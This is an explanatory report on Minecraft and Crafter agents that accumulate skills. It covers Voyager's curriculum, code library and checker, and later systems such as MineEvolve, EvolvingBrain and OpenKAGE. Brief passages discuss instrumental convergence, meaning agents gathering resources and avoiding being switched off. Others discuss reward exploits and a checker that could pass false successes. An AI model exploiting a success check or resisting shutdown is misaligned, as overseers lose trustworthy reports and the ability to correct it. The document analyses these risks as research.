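# Behaviour of open-ended skill-accumulating agents in Minecraft and procedurally generated worlds

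## What skill-accumulating agents are and which behaviours are in question

A skill-accumulating agent is an AI program built to keep learning new skills, with no fixed final task. Researchers place it in a large world, where it learns one skill after another for as long as the experiment runs. For example, it may learn to fell a tree, then make a tool from the wood, then dig with the tool. The world is often procedurally generated, meaning that an algorithm builds it from random numbers so that each copy is new to the agent. Much of this work uses the video game Minecraft, and the rest mostly uses simpler worlds that researchers wrote for the purpose.

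An agent with no final task has no natural stopping point, so the question is what it does as it continues. It might collect materials it has no use for, repeatedly exploit a flaw in the game, or settle into a few activities and ignore the rest of the world. Such behaviour could come from the agent's objective, the world, or rules the designers imposed. The cause matters because an agent may carry its objective into other settings, but not the quirks of Minecraft.

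### Agents, policies and rewards

In this field, an *agent* is a program that receives observations from a world and chooses what to do next. Its *policy* is the rule that maps its present situation to its next action. In recent work, a neural network usually computes this mapping.

*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out that the agent usually receives rewards without access to the function that computes them. If that function contains a mistake, the agent will learn from the mistaken rewards as readily as from the correct ones.

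An agent plays in *episodes*, after each of which the world starts afresh. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number a little below 1. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) applied the learning algorithm Dreamer to Minecraft with γ = 0.997. Each episode lasted until the player died or 36,000 steps (half an hour of play) had passed. With this γ, a reward 1,000 steps away, which is less than a minute, counts for about 5 per cent of the same reward now. A store of wood that leads to a reward ten minutes later is worth practically nothing to such an agent, unless it also brings some nearer reward.

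A *skill* is a reusable piece of behaviour. Some agents store each skill as program code, and others store each one as a separate neural-network policy. A single network can also hold many skills by taking a goal as an extra input and behaving differently for each goal.

### Minecraft and Crafter

Minecraft is a building and survival game with no required goal, set in a nearly endless world of cubic blocks. Players break blocks, carry the pieces in an inventory of 36 slots, and use fixed recipes to combine them into tools and other objects. In survival mode, they must also eat and avoid monsters, and they normally drop everything they are carrying when they die.

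Minecraft's crafting recipes require players to obtain items in sequence. The standard challenge for AI in the game is to obtain a diamond, and *VistaWise* (2025), which describes a Minecraft agent, lists twelve steps from a log to a diamond. The player cuts logs into planks and sticks, builds a crafting table and makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. The cobblestone goes into a stone pickaxe, for mining iron ore, and a furnace, for smelting the ore into ingots. With an iron pickaxe made from those ingots, the player can mine the diamond. Each pickaxe can mine something that the previous one could not. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to complete all the steps, according to Hafner and colleagues.

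Crafting requires small quantities of materials. In *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a set of cooperative Minecraft tasks, one log makes four planks and two planks make four sticks. Every pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of its material, according to the Minecraft wiki on Fandom, and a furnace takes eight cobblestones, according to the agent instructions in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026).

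| Object | Materials | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks | Pickaxes |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Cobblestone |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks | Iron ore |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestones | Iron ingots |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Diamond |

Getting a diamond takes at least three logs, eleven cobblestones, three pieces of iron ore and some fuel for the furnace. Players can need more because tools wear out and they use spare blocks as scaffolding. One skill in *VistaWise*, for example, stacks cobblestone underfoot to climb out of a hole. The minimum is still a useful comparison when an agent collects two hundred of one item.

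*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional version of Minecraft, because Minecraft is slow to run and it is unclear how to score an agent that may do anything. Every episode has a new map of 64 by 64 cells. The agent sees an area nine cells wide and seven high, along with a picture of its inventory, and chooses from 17 actions. The agent's food, water and rest levels fall over time, zombies appear in large numbers at night, and the episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

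Crafter has 22 achievements. Seven are for collecting things (a sapling, water, wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond), six for making pickaxes and swords, four for placing objects, and the remaining five for eating, fighting and waking up safely. The agent earns +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 with each health point. A second diamond earns nothing. To compare agents Hafner uses a different number, a geometric mean of the success rates sᵢ (in per cent) over all 22 achievements:

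S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Because of the logarithm, an agent usually gains more from starting to succeed at a new task than from improving at one it already does well. Going from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1 per cent of episodes adds about thirteen times as much to the sum as raising the success rate for collecting wood from 90 to 95 per cent.

### Three ways to make skills accumulate

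One approach uses a language model to propose tasks. Voyager, the best-known Minecraft agent of this type, has an automatic curriculum, which chooses the next task according to what the agent can already do, and a growing skill library, a store of program code from which it retrieves earlier solutions. Another approach uses a generator to supply ever-changing tasks or worlds. DeepMind's XLand agents train on a stream of generated games, and POET evolves obstacle courses together with the walkers that cross them. The third approach uses a *repertoire objective*, which rewards the agent for having or gaining many different skills, whatever it later uses them for. One example is empowerment, a measure in bits of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about from its present state.

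People often call all of these agents open-ended, but only the repertoire objective values breadth as such. When a language model or a generator supplies the tasks, each task is usually still scored. *MineEvolve* (2026), a recent Minecraft agent that learns from its own successes and failures, records a 1 or a 0 for every subgoal and induces a skill only from successful subgoals whose end state passes a check. The agent gets broader because new tasks keep arriving, but success still means reaching a specified result, so this is a *task reward*. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) makes a related distinction, arguing that learning many tasks is necessary for open-ended learning but not sufficient, since the agent must also generate its goals.

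Some borderline cases are better classed as task rewards, because someone wrote the list of accomplishments that count and anything outside it earns nothing. Crafter rewards an agent once for each of 22 different things, which resembles a reward for versatility. The Minecraft agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* is scored by the number of milestones it reaches, out of 24 and in any order.

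Agents that invent their own goals are harder to classify. Colas and colleagues describe them as also scoring each attempt, but with a function of their own. This report places them under the repertoire heading when they choose goals in order to master more of them and no outside list determines which goals they pursue. The survey distinguishes them from agents rewarded for surprise, novelty or information. Agents rewarded in those ways may see a great deal but be able to repeat very little of it.

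### Stockpiling, exploits and narrowness

*Stockpiling*, or hoarding, means gathering or keeping more of a resource than the agent's current and likely tasks need. To check for it, an observer counts what the agent holds and estimates what its tasks will use. Ten logs kept for a planned house are not a hoard, because they make forty planks, enough for a small hut. They become a hoard if the agent abandons the house and keeps the wood, or if it continues felling trees after it has all it needs. The hard part is establishing that the agent had a plan. An agent that runs on a language model often writes its plan down before it acts, but a neural-network policy writes nothing, so an observer can only check whether it later uses what it gathered.

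Some surpluses are by-products of other tasks. Sticks are crafted four at a time, even when a recipe needs two, and an agent that tunnels towards a diamond collects a lot of cobblestone. The unused cobblestone meets the definition of a stockpile, but the agent took no extra steps to collect it. A pile that the agent went out of its way to collect is much better evidence of a tendency to hoard.

Hafner trained an earlier version of Dreamer in Crafter for 50 million steps, fifty times the benchmark's normal budget, and saw it sometimes plant many saplings, defend them against monsters and eat the fruit. This is a borderline case because eating a plant earns its +1 reward only once per episode, which makes every sapling after the first surplus in terms of that reward. It is not stockpiling, however, because the agent will probably need the fruit. Its food keeps running down, and it can't unlock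 any more achievements if it starves.

An *exploit* is behaviour that scores well by using a flaw in the physics, the reward or the success check, against the designers' intention. An unexpected behaviour or shortcut is not an exploit if it uses no flaw and achieves the result the designers wanted. For example, the same Crafter agent dug through cave walls to attack skeletons from the side, and walled itself in at night. Nobody had programmed either trick, but both helped the agent survive within the rules, as the designers intended. A shortcut that uses a flaw to score against their intention is an exploit even if it does no harm.

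Designers sometimes make the game easier for an agent, and the resulting behaviour can look like an exploit. Hafner and colleagues sped up block-breaking in Minecraft because an agent that picks actions partly at random would almost never hold one button down for hundreds of steps. Their agent digs faster than a human player can, but this is not an exploit because they changed the rule deliberately.

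An agent is *narrow* if its repertoire covers only a few of the many kinds of activity its world permits. Judging this requires a list of those kinds, and *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a good one for Minecraft. It contains 3,452 small tasks in 11 categories and 41 subcategories, including combat, building, crafting, trading and animal care. An agent that only mines and crafts is narrow by this measure, however well it does both.

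An agent's behaviour is fairly compared only with what its actions and instructions left open to it. If its designers forbid it to build, its repertoire will be narrow compared with what Minecraft offers, and we can't infer anything about its objective from the lack of houses. Milder restrictions are common. The sample skills in *VistaWise*, all produced under the designers' direction, cover moving, digging, crafting and smelting on the way to a diamond. An agent with only those skills could not keep sheep.

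Narrowness can also come from the reward or from weak learning. In Hafner's 2021 tests, an agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm planted a sapling in 94 per cent of episodes and collected stone in 0.2 per cent. Late in training, its total reward was slightly higher than that of an agent trained with another algorithm, PPO, but its breadth score was slightly lower. These gaps are within the spread between runs, so they don't establish a difference between the algorithms, but they illustrate how an agent can collect reward by repeating easy tasks.

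### Why resource-gathering matters, and the question to answer

Stockpiling has the closest link of these behaviours to a long-standing worry about advanced AI. The hypothesis of *instrumental convergence*, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed, holds that sufficiently capable goal-directed agents will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims even when their final goals differ, because those aims are useful for many goals. A machine for making paperclips and a machine for solving a hard mathematical problem would both gain from more energy and computers and do worse if switched off, even if neither valued power for its own sake. The discussion of how far evidence from games generalises covers formal results on when this should happen.

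Minecraft seems a natural place to watch for this because wood is equally useful for a table, a boat or a house, but gathering there can be misleading evidence. The recipes require it for nearly everything, so an agent that gathers has shown only that it can play. It would be more informative to measure whether agents gather more than they need and, above all, whether that excess varies with their objective.

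The question is whether valuing a repertoire of skills makes an agent behave differently from rewarding it for tasks. There are arguments both ways. An agent that gains from being able to do many things has a reason to keep materials that leave its options open, and no recipe sets how much is enough. But it also has less reason to repeat one rewarding activity, and trying new things uses up materials.

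The cleanest test would put both objectives into the same world with the same actions. Crafter comes fairly close, because Hafner ran agents in it with and without the reward, for a million steps each. The three agents with the reward scored between 4.3 and 10.0 per cent. Of the two without it, the one seeking novel observations scored 2.0 per cent and the one seeking information scored 2.1, against 1.6 for random actions. The novelty-seeker also behaved differently from random play. It drank water in 52 per cent of episodes, against 9 for random play, but woke safely from sleep in only 8 per cent, against 94. These were short runs with 2021 methods, and the novelty-seeker was rewarded for meeting something new, not for building a repertoire of things it could do again.

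## Voyager: a language model that sets its own tasks and stores skills as code

Voyager is a Minecraft agent that plays by writing programs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it in *VOYAGER* by connecting the game to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest language model at the time, and asking the model to discover as many different things as possible. They trained no new network and kept GPT-4's weights fixed. The agent stores everything it learns as text, in a list of completed tasks, a list of failed ones, and a library of programs that worked.

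Voyager also plays without seeing the game, because the version of GPT-4 available to the team accepted only text. The model works from a written description of its surroundings and acts through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft characters. The designers therefore exert much of their influence through plain English instructions. Wang and colleagues publish these in an appendix, so readers can check whether the designers asked for a behaviour before attributing it to the agent.

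### From task to stored skill

Wang and colleagues show part of an attempt to make a stone shovel, which takes one cobblestone and two sticks. The rest of this example is based on their description of the system.

The cycle begins with a request to GPT-4 for a new task. The request contains the overall goal, the tasks the agent has completed and failed, and a description of its situation, including its inventory, its equipment and the kinds of block within 32 blocks of it. The description grows as the agent completes tasks, adding nearby creatures after five, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. From the fifteenth task onwards, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, also writes questions about the situation and answers them, using a Minecraft wiki if necessary. GPT-4 reasons about the agent's progress and then names a single task in a fixed format, such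 as "Craft 1 stone shovel".

Voyager then searches its skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for making a shovel, and another model converts the suggestion and recent messages from the game into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager adds to its next prompt the five stored programs whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings. For a shovel, these might include programs for mining cobblestone or making planks. Wang and colleagues tested 309 of these searches, and the top five results included the right skill 96.5 per cent of the time.

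GPT-4 now explains its plan and writes a JavaScript function. The function can call the retrieved skills and a set of basic commands that the designers supply, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`. GPT-4 decides what to do and in what order, and ordinary software carries out the commands. A single call to `mineBlock` can find blocks of the right kind, walk to them, dig them out and collect the pieces.

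The first program for the shovel fails, and the game reports that the sticks need two more planks and the shovel needs two more sticks. GPT-4 receives these messages with its old code and writes a new version that counts the sticks, then the planks, and fetches wood if there is too little. It also receives programming errors this way. In one case, its program to craft an "acacia axe" stopped because Minecraft has no such item, and the next version made a wooden axe out of acacia planks.

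After each run, a separate call to GPT-4 checks the agent's state against the task and returns true or false, with advice if the answer is false. If the task is to craft a stone shovel, for example, having one in the inventory counts as success. After a failure, GPT-4 tries again using the advice, up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the agent adds the task to its list of failed tasks and moves on, though it may return to the task later.

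Code that passes the check enters the library. GPT-3.5 describes the code in at most six sentences, and the library indexes it by the embedding of that description. Later programs can call it by name. The stored program for catching fish, for example, calls an earlier one that crafts a fishing rod.

In an outline of the published code, the programmer naem1023 counts five calls to a language model in one pass through this cycle: two to ask and answer questions, one to propose the task, one to write the program and one to check the result.

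### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues measured progress in *prompting iterations*, or rounds of writing and running code. Each task takes one to four iterations. They ran Voyager three times for 160 iterations each, and did the same with three other methods of using a language model as an agent. ReAct alternates reasoning with action, Reflexion adds self-criticism, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals.

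| Agent | Different items obtained in each run | Types of terrain crossed in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 8, 5, 12 |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 4, 1, 4 |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 1, 5 |
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 4 |

The paper's headline figure of 63 items is Voyager's average over three runs, 3.3 times AutoGPT's average. The exact ratio is uncertain with only three runs per method, but Voyager obtained more than twice as many items in its worst run as any other agent did in its best.

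The number of items is a rough measure of breadth. Minecraft counts oak, birch and spruce planks as different items, and the third run's total includes all three. It also counts raw and cooked mutton separately, and the agent probably collected the andesite, diorite and gravel just by digging through them. But the lists also include many items that an agent would not collect by accident, such as a spyglass, a clock and, in every run, a full suit of iron armour.

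Wang and colleagues had to adapt the rival agents from text tasks because no ready-made language-model agent for Minecraft existed. The largest ratio in the paper is for wooden tools, which Voyager made 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, taking an average of 6 iterations compared with 92. AutoGPT's runs varied widely, with a spread of 72 iterations. Voyager made stone tools after 11 iterations and iron tools after 21. It made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, after 102 iterations. The item list for that run includes a diamond sword but no diamond pickaxe.

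The researchers also tested whether the stored skills helped the agent in a new world. They emptied its inventory and set it four tasks there, with a limit of 50 iterations for each. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals, so the automatic curriculum was not used. The table gives the average number of iterations and, in brackets, the number of successful attempts.

| Task | Voyager with its library | Voyager without it | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
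|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (2 fewer or more; 3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

With the library, the compass runs were the most consistent, varying by about two iterations either way, while the golden sword runs varied by seven. None of the four objects appears in the item lists from Voyager's three earlier runs, though similar items do, including a water bucket and a clock.

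Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 of 12 without it. So the library mainly saved time, since GPT-4 could work out nearly everything from the basic commands and its own knowledge of the game. The library made more difference to AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four.

### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time. The largest loss came from replacing the automatic curriculum with a random one, which picked each task from 101 items Voyager had obtained before. The agent then found only about four items, 93 per cent fewer than with the automatic curriculum. Random selection will soon assign tasks the agent isn't ready for, such as making an iron helmet when it has no pickaxe.

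The Voyager paper also reports a test with a hand-written curriculum, which had ten steps leading to a diamond and required exactly the minimum amounts of wood, stone and iron. The agent also obtained fewer items with this curriculum than with the automatic one, but this is hardly a fair test of breadth, since the list ends at the diamond.

Without the checker, Voyager found 73 per cent fewer items, partly because of how the comparison was set up. The agent had no confirmation of success to end a task early, so it made four attempts at every task and covered only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The full system could move on after its first success at a task.

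The effect of removing the skill library took longer to appear. The agent reached stone tools about as quickly without the library (9 iterations, against 11 with it), but it took longer to reach iron, never made a diamond tool, and tended to stop finding new items late in the run. This is consistent with stored programs mattering most for objects that take many steps to make.

Voyager also depended heavily on the language model. The full GPT-4 version obtained 5.7 times as many different items as a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code and GPT-4 handled only the curriculum and the checking. Colle (2024), in *Improving embodied LLM agents' capabilities through collaboration*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried to run Voyager on open-source models and found that they failed at even the simplest Minecraft tasks. Performance improved when Colle let the agents talk to a collaborator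 and remember the corrections. Open models have advanced a great deal since then, so the result doesn't show what they can do now, but it suggests that Voyager's cycle of proposing, coding and checking achieves little with a weak model.

### Impossible tasks and wrong verdicts

GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as obtaining a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. Its programs contained similar mistakes. It tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel and sometimes called commands that the designers had not supplied. The agent moved on to another task after four failed attempts, which limited the damage from such errors.

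Voyager can also break a large task into illogical subgoals. MineDojo, the project that released the code, warns in the accompanying notes that this happens occasionally and advises users to rerun the step if the subgoals look flawed.

Wang and colleagues report that the checker also made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Such errors waste attempts and can keep a working program out of the library.

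Its instructions also allow the opposite error, because it mostly checks what the agent has at the end rather than what changed. In one worked example, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, but the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight. A full hunger bar counts as proof that the agent has eaten, even if it was never hungry. The example for planting wheat accepts farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks, so an agent standing beside a village field would pass without planting anything.

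A false success does more lasting harm than a false failure because it adds a broken program to the library. Wang and colleagues don't report counts of either error or describe any case in which Voyager exploited the weakness. Colle's log of failures with other models includes a hallucinated success.

### Roaming and narrowness

Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, and its designers had asked for roaming in two separate prompts. The task-selection prompt rules out building or digging a shelter, even at night, on the grounds that the agent should explore and not stay in one place. The code-writing prompt calls for exploring often, in a random direction each time, before mining or fighting.

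However, instructions alone don't make an agent travel. The other agents were also told to explore the world and collect as many items as possible, but they often stayed in one small area. Voyager kept moving because of its prompts and got so far because its code worked, so its travels aren't evidence that GPT-4 would choose to explore without being told to.

The designers' influence on the range of activities is even clearer. The prompt for choosing tasks lists mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook and equip as formats, and excludes all placing, building, planting and trading because the checker receives no images of the screen and would have difficulty confirming the result. Building and trading are each a category in MCU, the list of Minecraft tasks used here to measure breadth. A Voyager run without a house or a farm is therefore narrow by that measure, but GPT-4 was instructed not to choose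 those tasks.

An experiment with human helpers supports this explanation. Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a large stone frame that leads to another part of the game, when people looked at the screen and criticised the result in the checker's place, or broke the job into smaller steps in place of the curriculum. Voyager had a lot of help, though, and the designers also excluded building tasks from the prompt for GPT-3.5's questions because they considered them too hard for the agent.

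The ban was also wider than the checker required, since one of the checker's examples is a planting task, which it judges from the list of nearby blocks. That test is easy to fool, as the village field shows, but it suggests the designers could have allowed some farming with a slightly better description of the world.

No published comparison removed only one instruction at a time, so we don't know whether GPT-4 would have built shelters without the ban or spent its time mining and crafting anyway. Its knowledge of Minecraft comes largely from what people have written about the game, and much of the advice they give is about getting better tools.

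### Collecting and surplus

Voyager's designers prompted it to seek rare resources, better equipment and new discoveries, and to repeat a task only when it needed more materials for something harder. The long lists of different items it collected are therefore what they requested, while piling up one material goes against their instructions.

The system's design could produce some surplus anyway. The checker counts exceeding a target as success. In one example, the task is to mine three logs and the agent passes with four, and nothing in the system penalises the extra log. For the first seven tasks, GPT-4 also receives only part of the inventory when choosing a task, and that part excludes cobblestone.

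Stored programs could add to the surplus. The code prompt specifies generic functions, but several of the published skills have a fixed quantity built in. One mines ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, a stone found far underground, without checking how many the agent already has. Another smelts five pieces of iron. If a later program needs three blocks of cobbled deepslate and calls the first skill, the agent will collect seven too many. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

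The world's rules made it easy for Voyager to keep things. When Voyager died, it reappeared nearby with its inventory intact, whereas players normally lose their belongings. It also picked up its crafting table and furnace after each program, so it didn't need to make new ones. Under these rules, an agent has no reason to build up a reserve against disaster or to limit what it carries until it runs out of room.

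The difficulty setting is less clear. MineDojo tells users of the published code to create the world in Creative mode, where materials are free, and on Peaceful difficulty, which has no hostile monsters. These settings can't have applied throughout a run, because Voyager ran short of planks and its item lists include gunpowder and an ender pearl, which usually come from monsters. MineDojo also tells users to allow cheats, which let a program change both settings by command, and the published code probably did so.

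When the inventory fills up, Voyager can put things in a chest. In one example in the checker's prompt, the task is to deposit useless items until only 20 of the 36 slots are occupied. The agent still has 28 in use, so it fails and gets advice to put away its granite, feathers and leather, among other things. The figure of 20 appears nowhere else in the prompts. It probably reached the checker as background to this task, which would mean the designers had a rule for clearing a crowded inventory. Such a rule helps an agent that seeks new items, because a full inventory has no room for them.

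The commands listed in Voyager's prompt include one for depositing items in a chest but none for throwing them away, so a chest full of stone is poor evidence that Voyager was trying to keep the stone.

The same example includes item quantities, which are rarely given. The chest holds 75 cobblestones, and the agent is carrying 22 pieces of granite and 23 of cobbled deepslate. Wang and colleagues don't say where the example came from, but it seems to come from actual play. The items fill exactly 28 slots if each spare tool takes its own slot, and every kind of item in the inventory also appears in the list from Voyager's third run.

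Most of the stone is what any tunnelling agent would accumulate. The 18 cobblestone walls are harder to explain, because walls have to be crafted and an agent with no building tasks has little use for them. One possible explanation is that a program gave the `craftItem` command the number of walls wanted, when the command takes the number of times to follow the recipe. The recipe makes six walls, so entering 3 to get three walls would produce 18.

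Another inventory in the appendix is much smaller, with 4 cobblestones, 7 planks and 4 pieces of raw iron. Two inventories are too few to show whether the agent habitually stockpiles. Even a large amount of iron would not have been suspicious in these runs, because a suit of iron armour takes 24 ingots and the designers had asked for better equipment.

The published results don't show whether Voyager stockpiled, because Wang and colleagues recorded which items it obtained but not how many of each. Their hand-written curriculum specified exact amounts, so it would have been a good baseline for judging a surplus, but they used it only to compare the number of different items obtained.

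They did not measure waste or damage to the world either. According to naem1023's outline, the program takes back any blocks the agent placed during a failed attempt, so abandoned structures should be rare. The outline includes no such step for blocks the agent dug out, trees it cut down or animals it killed.

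## How broad later Minecraft agents became, and how they reuse stored skills

Later Minecraft agents do a wider range of things than Voyager did. They have built huts and staircases, planted wheat, and killed the Ender Dragon, the closest thing Minecraft has to a final boss. Most of the added variety appeared when designers asked for it, which supports the view that Voyager was narrow because of its instructions. Stored skills also help, but there is only weak evidence that a growing library keeps multiplying an agent's abilities.

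### Building, once the agent can see

Voyager excluded building because its checker had no visual input for verifying the result. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and gave each part of the system a screenshot from the agent's viewpoint. It also replaced the prompt lines that discouraged construction with encouragement to build.

They then asked the agent to build five types of structure, with ten attempts at each, and checked the results by hand. It built seven poles, six staircases, two walls, two pyramids and one Nether portal. It succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts in flat worlds but 6 of 25 in ordinary terrain, where it often failed to find a level place to work. When it chose its own projects, it built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations.

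The checker passed 20 of the 50 test attempts, two more than it should have, and both mistakes were pyramids.

Because the model, the images and the prompts all changed, we can't tell how much of the building came from seeing screenshots and how much from prompts that allowed it. Screenshots alone didn't help with Voyager's old activities. With nearly the original prompts, GPT-4o needed 25 iterations to make an iron pickaxe without screenshots and 27 with them, and succeeded in two of three runs either way. The final prompts also favour building, and Smyth and Suglia leave a more balanced version to future work.

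One of the new instructions is to gather 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before any build, so dirt in this agent's inventory is not evidence of hoarding.

### Storing warnings as well as solutions

Voyager's library contains only programs that passed the check. Two systems from 2026 also store lessons from failure.

In *MineEvolve*, a language model plans and STEVE-1, a neural network that follows short text instructions, operates the keyboard and mouse. If the agent keeps walking near a block without gaining anything, the system writes a "remedy" that describes the situation, the mistake and a fix, such as clearing the obstruction or taking another route. A filter rejects vague advice such as "try again". When the agent gets stuck later, the planner keeps the finished part of its plan and uses relevant remedies to rewrite the rest.

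With Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner, the full system completed 37 per cent of the harder tasks, which involved iron, redstone, diamond and armour. It completed 27 per cent when it built its remedies only from records of success or failure, without details such as inventory changes. Remedies alone worked better than stored solutions alone on all four groups of tasks.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolvingBrain*, ran a more direct comparison by giving the same models the same tasks with and without stored skills. Their system collects attempts at 90 training goals. For each failure, it writes a "trap skill" describing how to recognise the problem, what to avoid and how to recover. It then retries the task and revises the skill if the problem persists. From the good attempts, it extracts plans for whole tasks, procedures for single steps and general principles. Liu and colleagues then froze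 the library and tested it on 116 new tasks. The table gives the percentage completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No stored skills | Solutions only | Solutions and traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7 | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8 | 74.6 | 78.8 |

Most of the improvement in the smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B, came from the solutions. In the other two models, more than 40 per cent of the improvement came from the traps. A plausible reason is that a strong model has already learned how to make most objects in Minecraft, but not how this particular set of commands tends to fail.

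Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an attempt to make a piston. Without stored skills, Kimi-K3 kept rewording its search commands until it had used all 60 rounds, and never obtained the iron it needed. With stored skills, it also dug fruitlessly at first, almost to the bottom of the world. It then retrieved a warning to stop at bedrock, check whether its position and inventory had changed, and try a different kind of command. It finished the task in 27 rounds.

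More detailed skills are not always better. Kimi-K3's success rate fell 5.2 points when it had to use the detailed skills every time, while Qwen3.8-27B's fell 6.6 points when it got only the general principles.

Neither EvolvingBrain nor MineEvolve was tested for breadth. EvolvingBrain's Minecraft tasks count as complete when the agent holds the required item, and MineEvolve's tasks are all part of the progression from wooden tools to diamond equipment. Their scores show that agents became more reliable at gathering and crafting, which Voyager could already do.

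### Agents that share skills between worlds

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Three agents live in separate copies of the same world for 30 game days, and each sets its own goal every morning. Their prompt names survival, exploration and building as long-term aims and tells them to stock resources and make a home, so a full chest would again reflect the designers' wishes. The paper reports milestones and deaths but not how much of each material the agents kept.

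At the end of each day, the world pauses and each agent reviews what happened. It separates private memories, such as the location of its camp, from lessons that could help the other agents. Every two days, another language model merges the written lessons of all three agents into a shared store. Skills are shared as unchanged code, which the other agents can call from the next morning.

The agents start with basic actions such as digging one block, placing one block or following a recipe. They have nothing like Voyager's `mineBlock`, so they must write such routines themselves. Their skills include digging a sloping tunnel, climbing back to the surface, sealing a shelter, pouring water from a bucket and building a hut with a door. One agent irrigated a wheat field, washed away part of the crop, then repaired and replanted the field. It had been prompted to build, and none of the prompt's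 three aims mentions farming.

Yuan and colleagues ran this system ten times with each of four models. They also ran a version that kept the planner but carried nothing over between days. The table covers 30 agents in each condition.

| Model | Agents with diamond tools, without stored knowledge | With it | Deaths per agent, without | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 | 24 | 27.9 | 16.2 |
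| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 28 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| hy4-preview | 29 | 13 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 10 | 64.9 | 42.1 |

Stored knowledge reduced deaths with all four models, but the number of agents with diamond tools rose with two models and fell with the other two. Lessons about danger may have made some agents too cautious. However, on hy4-preview, agents with stored knowledge also earned about four times as many experience points per life, so they hadn't simply stopped doing things.

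The results were better for obsidian, a hard rock that agents need for a Nether portal. For every model, some agents that had stored knowledge obtained obsidian, but none of the 120 agents without stored knowledge did.

This comparison removes all memory, not just the skills. A narrower test, run only on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, removed the skills and transferable lessons but kept the private memories. In that test, 15 of 30 agents made diamond tools and none got obsidian, compared with 24 and 6 with the full system. Results varied widely between runs, and Yuan and colleagues say that ten runs per condition are too few to show which component matters.

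They also adapted Voyager to the same basic actions, removing its ready-made commands. Only 1 of 30 agents made a diamond tool, and the average agent died 229 times. This is a poor guide to the original Voyager, but it suggests how much of its success depended on code that people had written for it.

### Whether a library compounds ability

A skill library compounds an agent's ability if the agent builds new skills on old ones. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) examined systems that build libraries for solving mathematics problems and found that these systems seldom reused what they had stored. An agent with a large library can owe its success to something else, such as repeated attempts.

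In OpenKAGE, Minecraft agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash called stored skills 5,732 times across ten runs, about once for every five programs they ran. In 62 per cent of those calls, the agent used a skill that another agent had written. One program for climbing to the surface, written on the second day, had succeeded 114 times by the thirtieth.

However, the calls were concentrated on a minority of the skills. The average group ended with about 132 skills, or roughly 1,300 across ten groups, but the agents called only 462 different ones. About two thirds of the stored skills seem never to have been used. The rest averaged twelve calls each, so the criticism from mathematics applies to most of this library but not to the skills the agents called.

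Agents can reuse skills often without those skills compounding. When Yuan and colleagues stopped agents from sharing, each had about 40 skills instead of 132, yet 21 of 30 still made diamond tools, compared with 24 when they shared. Sharing may have mattered more for obsidian, which 6 agents obtained with it and 2 without. Groups of three, five and eight agents on a smaller model progressed about equally far, whereas larger groups should have progressed further if libraries compounded strongly. However, each group size was run only once.

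Stored knowledge also helped a new group running on a different model. Seven of nine agents that began with an earlier group's store found diamonds, compared with three of nine that began with nothing. Every run used the same world, so part of the benefit could have come from knowing the map. The agents were told to leave coordinates out of their shared lessons, but nobody checked that they did.

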